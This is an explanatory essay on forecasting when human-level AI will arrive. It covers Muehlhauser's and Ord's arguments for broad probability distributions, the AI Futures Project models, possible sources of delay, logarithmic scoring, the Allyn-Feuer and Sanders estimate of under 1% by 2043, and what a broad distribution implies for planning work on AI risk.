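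Muehlhauser concluded in a 2013 article for MIRI that nobody should be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. He opened the article with a 2009 discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about when someone would build an AI smart enough to improve itself. Yudkowsky expected it within one to ten decades, while Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable.

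If F(t) is the probability of arrival within t years of 2013, the two limits are

F(30) < 70%

F(100) > 30%

The 70th percentile therefore has to be later than 2043, and the 30th percentile earlier than 2113. Muehlhauser thought these limits constrained his distribution a good deal, but they don't require a wide one, since someone certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2060 satisfies both.

Most current forecasts stay within the first limit. The median answers on the 2026 panel imply roughly a 27% chance of AGI by 2043, and the worked mixture gives 53%. Daniel Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution for TED-AI, which Toby Ord discusses in *Broad Timelines*, falls outside it, with a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037.

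Evidence since 2013 has weakened the first limit without overturning it. Muehlhauser argued for it partly because he knew of no trend that was steady enough to extrapolate and that would clearly imply human-level AI once it reached a certain level. METR's time horizons roughly meet the first condition but not the second, because nobody knows how long a horizon would imply human-level AI. Someone who gives 76% by 2037 can now cite measurements that did not exist in 2013, so the charge of "pretending to know too much" no longer holds. But many people who have seen the same measurements still give probabilities far below 70%.

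The second limit has held up better. Davidson's prior gives only a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, which almost certainly violates the limit, but that prior excludes by design any evidence about what AI can do.

### Ord's argument from lasting disagreement

Ord argues that everyone's distribution should be broad. His own is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years, or 2029 to 2126.

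The distribution should be wide partly because well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years. When two equally good judges disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time, but a judge with a narrow range gives almost no weight to the other being right. Suppose one forecaster thinks arrival is equally likely at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and another thinks it equally likely at any time from the start of 2040 to the end of 2059. Their 80% ranges cover about 3 and 16 years. If each gives the other's forecast as much weight as their own, both end up with an 80% range of about 28 years, from late 2027 to the start of 2056.

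The second reason is that many experts already have broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped so much that Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a decent forecast.

The argument depends on the people who disagree being equally good judges. It also matters whether the disagreement is shrinking. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, who observes that before ChatGPT a "short" forecast meant ten to twenty years and a "long" one meant more than thirty. By 2025, "short" meant about five years and "long" meant ten to twenty. The forecasts are now much closer in years, but no closer in proportion, because the long one is still at least twice the short one.

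Ord's distribution is wide partly because the event it forecasts is loosely defined. A reader objected that three versions of the event could be years apart: when AI could take over, when it makes half of all people unemployable, and when it doubles technological progress. Ord accepted this but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. With a precise threshold such as 99% of remote jobs, the forecast depends on the last 1%, which may be jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons.

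### Inputs, models and unknown mistakes

A forecaster can be unsure about a model's inputs, which model to use, and whether any existing model is right. Published ranges usually reflect uncertainty about the inputs best, because a computer can draw input values at random and rerun the model many times. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this method with Eli Lifland's inputs gave a median arrival date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder (AC), and a 90th percentile of 2062.

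Changing the model can matter as much as changing the inputs. With typical inputs, the group's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted December 2031. About two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before that point. Three other factors added about a year each: new estimates of other inputs, slower growth in computing and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. The group says these improvements changed its views more than any new evidence did. The new model gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

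A single disputed assumption can have a similar effect. Kokotajlo preferred to assume that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. Assuming steady doubling instead, with the other inputs unchanged, delayed the predicted arrival of the AC by five years, to 2034.

No calculation can measure the chance that every model is wrong, so forecasters adjust for it by judgment. Lifland moved the median for an AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, to account for possible model errors and training data shortages. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. Widening in both directions seems better, because in November 2026 progress turned out to have been faster than the model predicted.

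The group also applies Gott's argument to trends, using the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The fast growth in time horizons since the start of 2024 had lasted about three years by the end of 2026, so its chance of lasting at least m more years is 3/(3 + m). That gives it a 55% chance of lasting until July 2029, when the 80% horizon would reach 2,000 hours, and a 38% chance of lasting until October 2031, when it would reach 200,000 hours. The trend could end by speeding up as well as by slowing down, so these figures support widening the distribution more than shifting it later.

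### What could cause a long delay

Probability on late dates should correspond to something that could delay human-level AI. The main candidates are a plateau in the resources for AI, a missing insight and a halt to AI development.

Limits on chip production, investment, energy or the supply of researchers could cause AI progress to plateau. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, partly because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, at the same pace. The evidence from 2026 so far points against a slowdown, but these limits could still cause one.

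Kokotajlo found it especially plausible that AI lacked two abilities: learning continuously on the job, and learning from as little data as people need. AI may have come only a small fraction of the way to human level on them. A missing insight makes the tail especially long because researchers can't predict when they will find it. If they have a constant 3% annual hazard of finding it, the median wait is 23 years, and there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 77.

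A halt could be deliberate or accidental. Muehlhauser noted that the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter both thought the most likely obstacle was people deciding not to build machines more powerful than themselves. Ord adds that China might invade Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips.

Several obstacles can together create a substantial chance of delay, even if each is unlikely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a plateau, a 20% chance of a missing insight and a 10% chance of a halt, and that the three are independent. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%. Even a forecaster who expects human-level AI in three years if nothing goes wrong should then allow about a 42% chance of at least one obstacle, though some delays would be short.

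People who expect human-level AI early have a good answer to the possibility that an insight is missing, because AI could help find it. If AI speeds up the search for ideas tenfold, the hazard rate for finding the insight rises from 3% to 30% a year, and the median wait falls from 23 years to 2.3. Kokotajlo therefore expects such insights soon after AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. The argument is weaker for a plateau, because factories and power stations take time to build, and it doesn't apply to a deliberate halt.

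### The case for a narrower distribution

Forecasters have far more evidence than they did in 2013, which ought to reduce their uncertainty, but they should be wary of narrowing a forecast just because several methods agree. In August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that its authors felt somewhat more confident because their methods and data had improved. Less than three months later they made their largest revision of the year.

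Disagreement may also exaggerate how uncertain the date is, if some of the people who disagree have been slow to change their minds. Mowshowitz thinks people could have made many of the November revisions months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. Todd's finding that nearly everyone but company leaders had underestimated recent progress fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, Ord's equal weights give too much weight to people who predict late dates.

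But people sometimes predict late dates because they have better judgment. Ari Allyn-Feuer, a bioinformatician who works on AI in the drug industry, wrote in 2016 that highly automated cars would not be on the market or close to it by 2021, because so many different rare situations come up on the road. Several major car companies had said otherwise, and he was right. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks the probability of a SAR in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, lower than Lifland and colleagues do, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

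### Scoring a narrow forecast against a broad one

Vagueness also reduces accuracy, which a *logarithmic score* can measure. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. The forecasts in this table are invented.

| Arrival | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast | Narrow score minus broad score |
|---|---|---|---|
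| 2027–2031 | 60% | 15% | +1.39 |
| 2032–2046 | 37% | 40% | −0.08 |
| 2047–2061 | 1% | 15% | −2.71 |
| 2062–2100 | 1% | 15% | −2.71 |
| After 2100 or never | 1% | 15% | −2.71 |

If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2031, the narrow forecaster gains ln(60/15), or 1.39, relative to the wider one. If it arrives after 2046 or never, the narrow forecaster loses ln(15/1), or 2.71. The two nearly tie if it arrives in 2032–2046. Excluding that case, the narrow forecaster scores better on average only if the probability of arrival by the end of 2031 is more than 2.71 / (1.39 + 2.71) = 66%.

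Someone who believes the narrow probabilities expects to gain 0.72 on average from the narrow forecast, because the three bad outcomes have a total probability of only 3%. They can therefore prefer that forecast without being 66% confident in the first period. Someone who believes the broad probabilities expects the narrow forecaster to lose 1.04 on average. Both get their best expected score by stating what they believe, so nobody has a reason to make their forecast wider than their beliefs.

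Giving an outcome a very low probability leads to a large loss if that outcome occurs. Suppose the narrow forecaster raises each 1% to 5% and lowers the 60% to 48%. The gain from arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 1.39 to 1.16, but the loss from arrival after 2046 falls from 2.71 to 1.10. The break-even point drops from 66% to 49%. A forecaster can therefore keep a sharp peak and, by giving up a little of the gain, greatly reduce the loss from having misjudged the tail.

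### How wide forecasters' own ranges are

The next table compares published ranges. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a higher bar than TED-AI. The AI Futures Project defines ASI as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the typical professional.

| Forecaster and date | Event | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
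|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | AC | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | AC | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | TED-AI | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | ASI | 2027 | – | 2195 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | ASI | 2028 | – | 2165 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | 2126 |

People who expect human-level AI early can still have wide distributions. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it much sooner than most experts, yet their January ranges for ASI span 168 and 137 years. Ord's range, which is for a different event, spans 97 years. Forecasters can also agree about the median while each is very uncertain about the date. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on AI safety and similar risks, 59 respondents gave their median dates for AGI, and the middle half of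 those dates fell between roughly 2032 and 2037. Each respondent could still have had a range as wide as Kokotajlo's.

Lifland's two AC forecasts show how evidence narrowed the distribution in 2026. The second has almost the same 10th percentile as the first, but its median is about two and a half years earlier and its 90th percentile about fifteen years earlier.

In January, Lifland and colleagues put their 10th percentile for ASI at 2027 or 2028, which gave it about a 10% chance by then. In November, they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The events differ, but they have moved a lot of probability into the next year.

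That need not shorten the tail much. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of arrival before 2028 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2195. New evidence raises the first figure to 50% but doesn't change what the forecaster would expect if AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2027. The probability of arrival in any later period shrinks by a factor of 50/90, so the chance of arrival after 2195 falls only to 5.6%. The new 90th percentile is the date that used to be the 82nd percentile. A forecaster can therefore give a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 and still have a range of many decades. The November figures also assume no deliberate slowdown, so they leave out one of the main causes of late arrival.

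### An estimate of under 1% by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the most confident prediction of late arrival. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting tournaments. He and Allyn-Feuer entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" required AI to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and to be in use on a large scale. It estimated the chance of each step needed to reach that point, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

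| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% |
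| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Multiplying many probabilities almost always produces a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. Even if each of the ten steps had an 80% chance, the combined probability would be only 11%. The method is valid as long as the list contains no unnecessary steps and each probability accounts for the success of the earlier steps.

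The second condition is easy to get wrong. For example, ten steps might each have a 90% chance of success if AI speeds up research and a 30% chance if it doesn't, with the two cases equally likely. Each step alone then has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The correct chance that all ten succeed is 17%, because each success makes it more likely that AI is speeding up research, which raises the chance of the next. The second step has a 75% chance once the first has succeeded, and the third has an 84% chance once the first two have.

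Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they made this adjustment. They assumed, for example, that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also thought success in AI would make some later steps harder, since governments would be more likely to regulate it and rivals more likely to go to war over it.

Another objection, from a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that many of the steps are obstacles that make AGI harder to reach without making it impossible, and unusual success in one area can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms can compensate for expensive chips, and a clever enough AI can do useful work with mediocre robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in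 2.

Sanders replied that the 70% for wars was the chance of avoiding a war bad enough to delay AGI past 2043, and that most wars would not delay it that long. He thought the low total came from uncertainty about each step, and that the critic was taking the more confident position. He identified the main disagreement as how quickly AI would improve itself, and accepted that if this happens fast, their conditional probabilities will look too low and too independent.

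Breaking the question into steps is a strength of the essay because it shows which numbers a sceptic has to dispute. For instance, the cost estimate assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, whereas Cotra's figure was 10¹⁵. Raising the probability of that step from 16% to 90% would bring the total to only about 2%, so no single estimate accounts for the conclusion.

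However, 0.4% is falsely precise as a final probability and leaves almost no room for error in the framework. If there is a 10% chance that the framework is badly wrong, and the chance of AGI by 2043 would then be 50%, the overall probability is 5.4%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of error. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.4% scores only 0.10 better than a forecast of 10% if AGI does not arrive by 2043, but 3.2 worse if it does. The lower forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance is below about 3%. The strict definition makes a low probability more reasonable than it would be for TED-AI, but it can't justify that much confidence in an estimate built from ten guesses.

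### Whether a broad distribution should change people's work

Ord thinks people should prepare for the whole range of dates. Officials may be tempted to choose whichever credible date suits them, which Ord compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year. Waiting for the uncertainty to resolve is no better, because that may not happen until it is too late to do much. Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk are neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book.

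Suppose a project takes T years and is worthless if AI arrives first. Its expected value is its value on completion times 1 − F(T), where F(T) is the chance of arrival within T years. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its value in expectation. It beats a quick project if it would be worth more than 1.25 times as much. If the chance of arrival is 50%, it has to be worth more than twice as much, and at 75%, more than four times. Ord guesses that for people whose best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

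In reply, one author agrees that distributions should be broad but argues that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. The author gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance of happening within two and a half years. The author also argues that effort matters more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem, the risks are greater, and the world will still resemble the one people are planning for. Work aimed at early arrival is usually useful if AI arrives later, while the reverse is less often true.

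This claim about influence can matter as much as the date. Suppose a quick project is worth three times as much if AI arrives within five years as it is if AI arrives later. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the book now has to be worth 1.75 times the quick project's ordinary value, instead of 1.25 times. With a 50% chance, it has to be worth four times as much, instead of twice. Ord agrees that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes outweighs the chance that a slower project finishes too late. Their dispute is partly about the size of that advantage.

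Other readers doubted that work aimed at early arrival is harmless if AI comes late. One pointed out that AI companies justify pushing ahead by saying that powerful AI is coming soon anyway and that they should be the ones to build it safely. Another thought people were preparing badly for early arrival, because they worked too much on making AI safe in time and too little on gaining more time. On that view, people can partly choose the date, and a forecaster who assumes no deliberate slowdown leaves out the response most clearly needed if AI is coming early.
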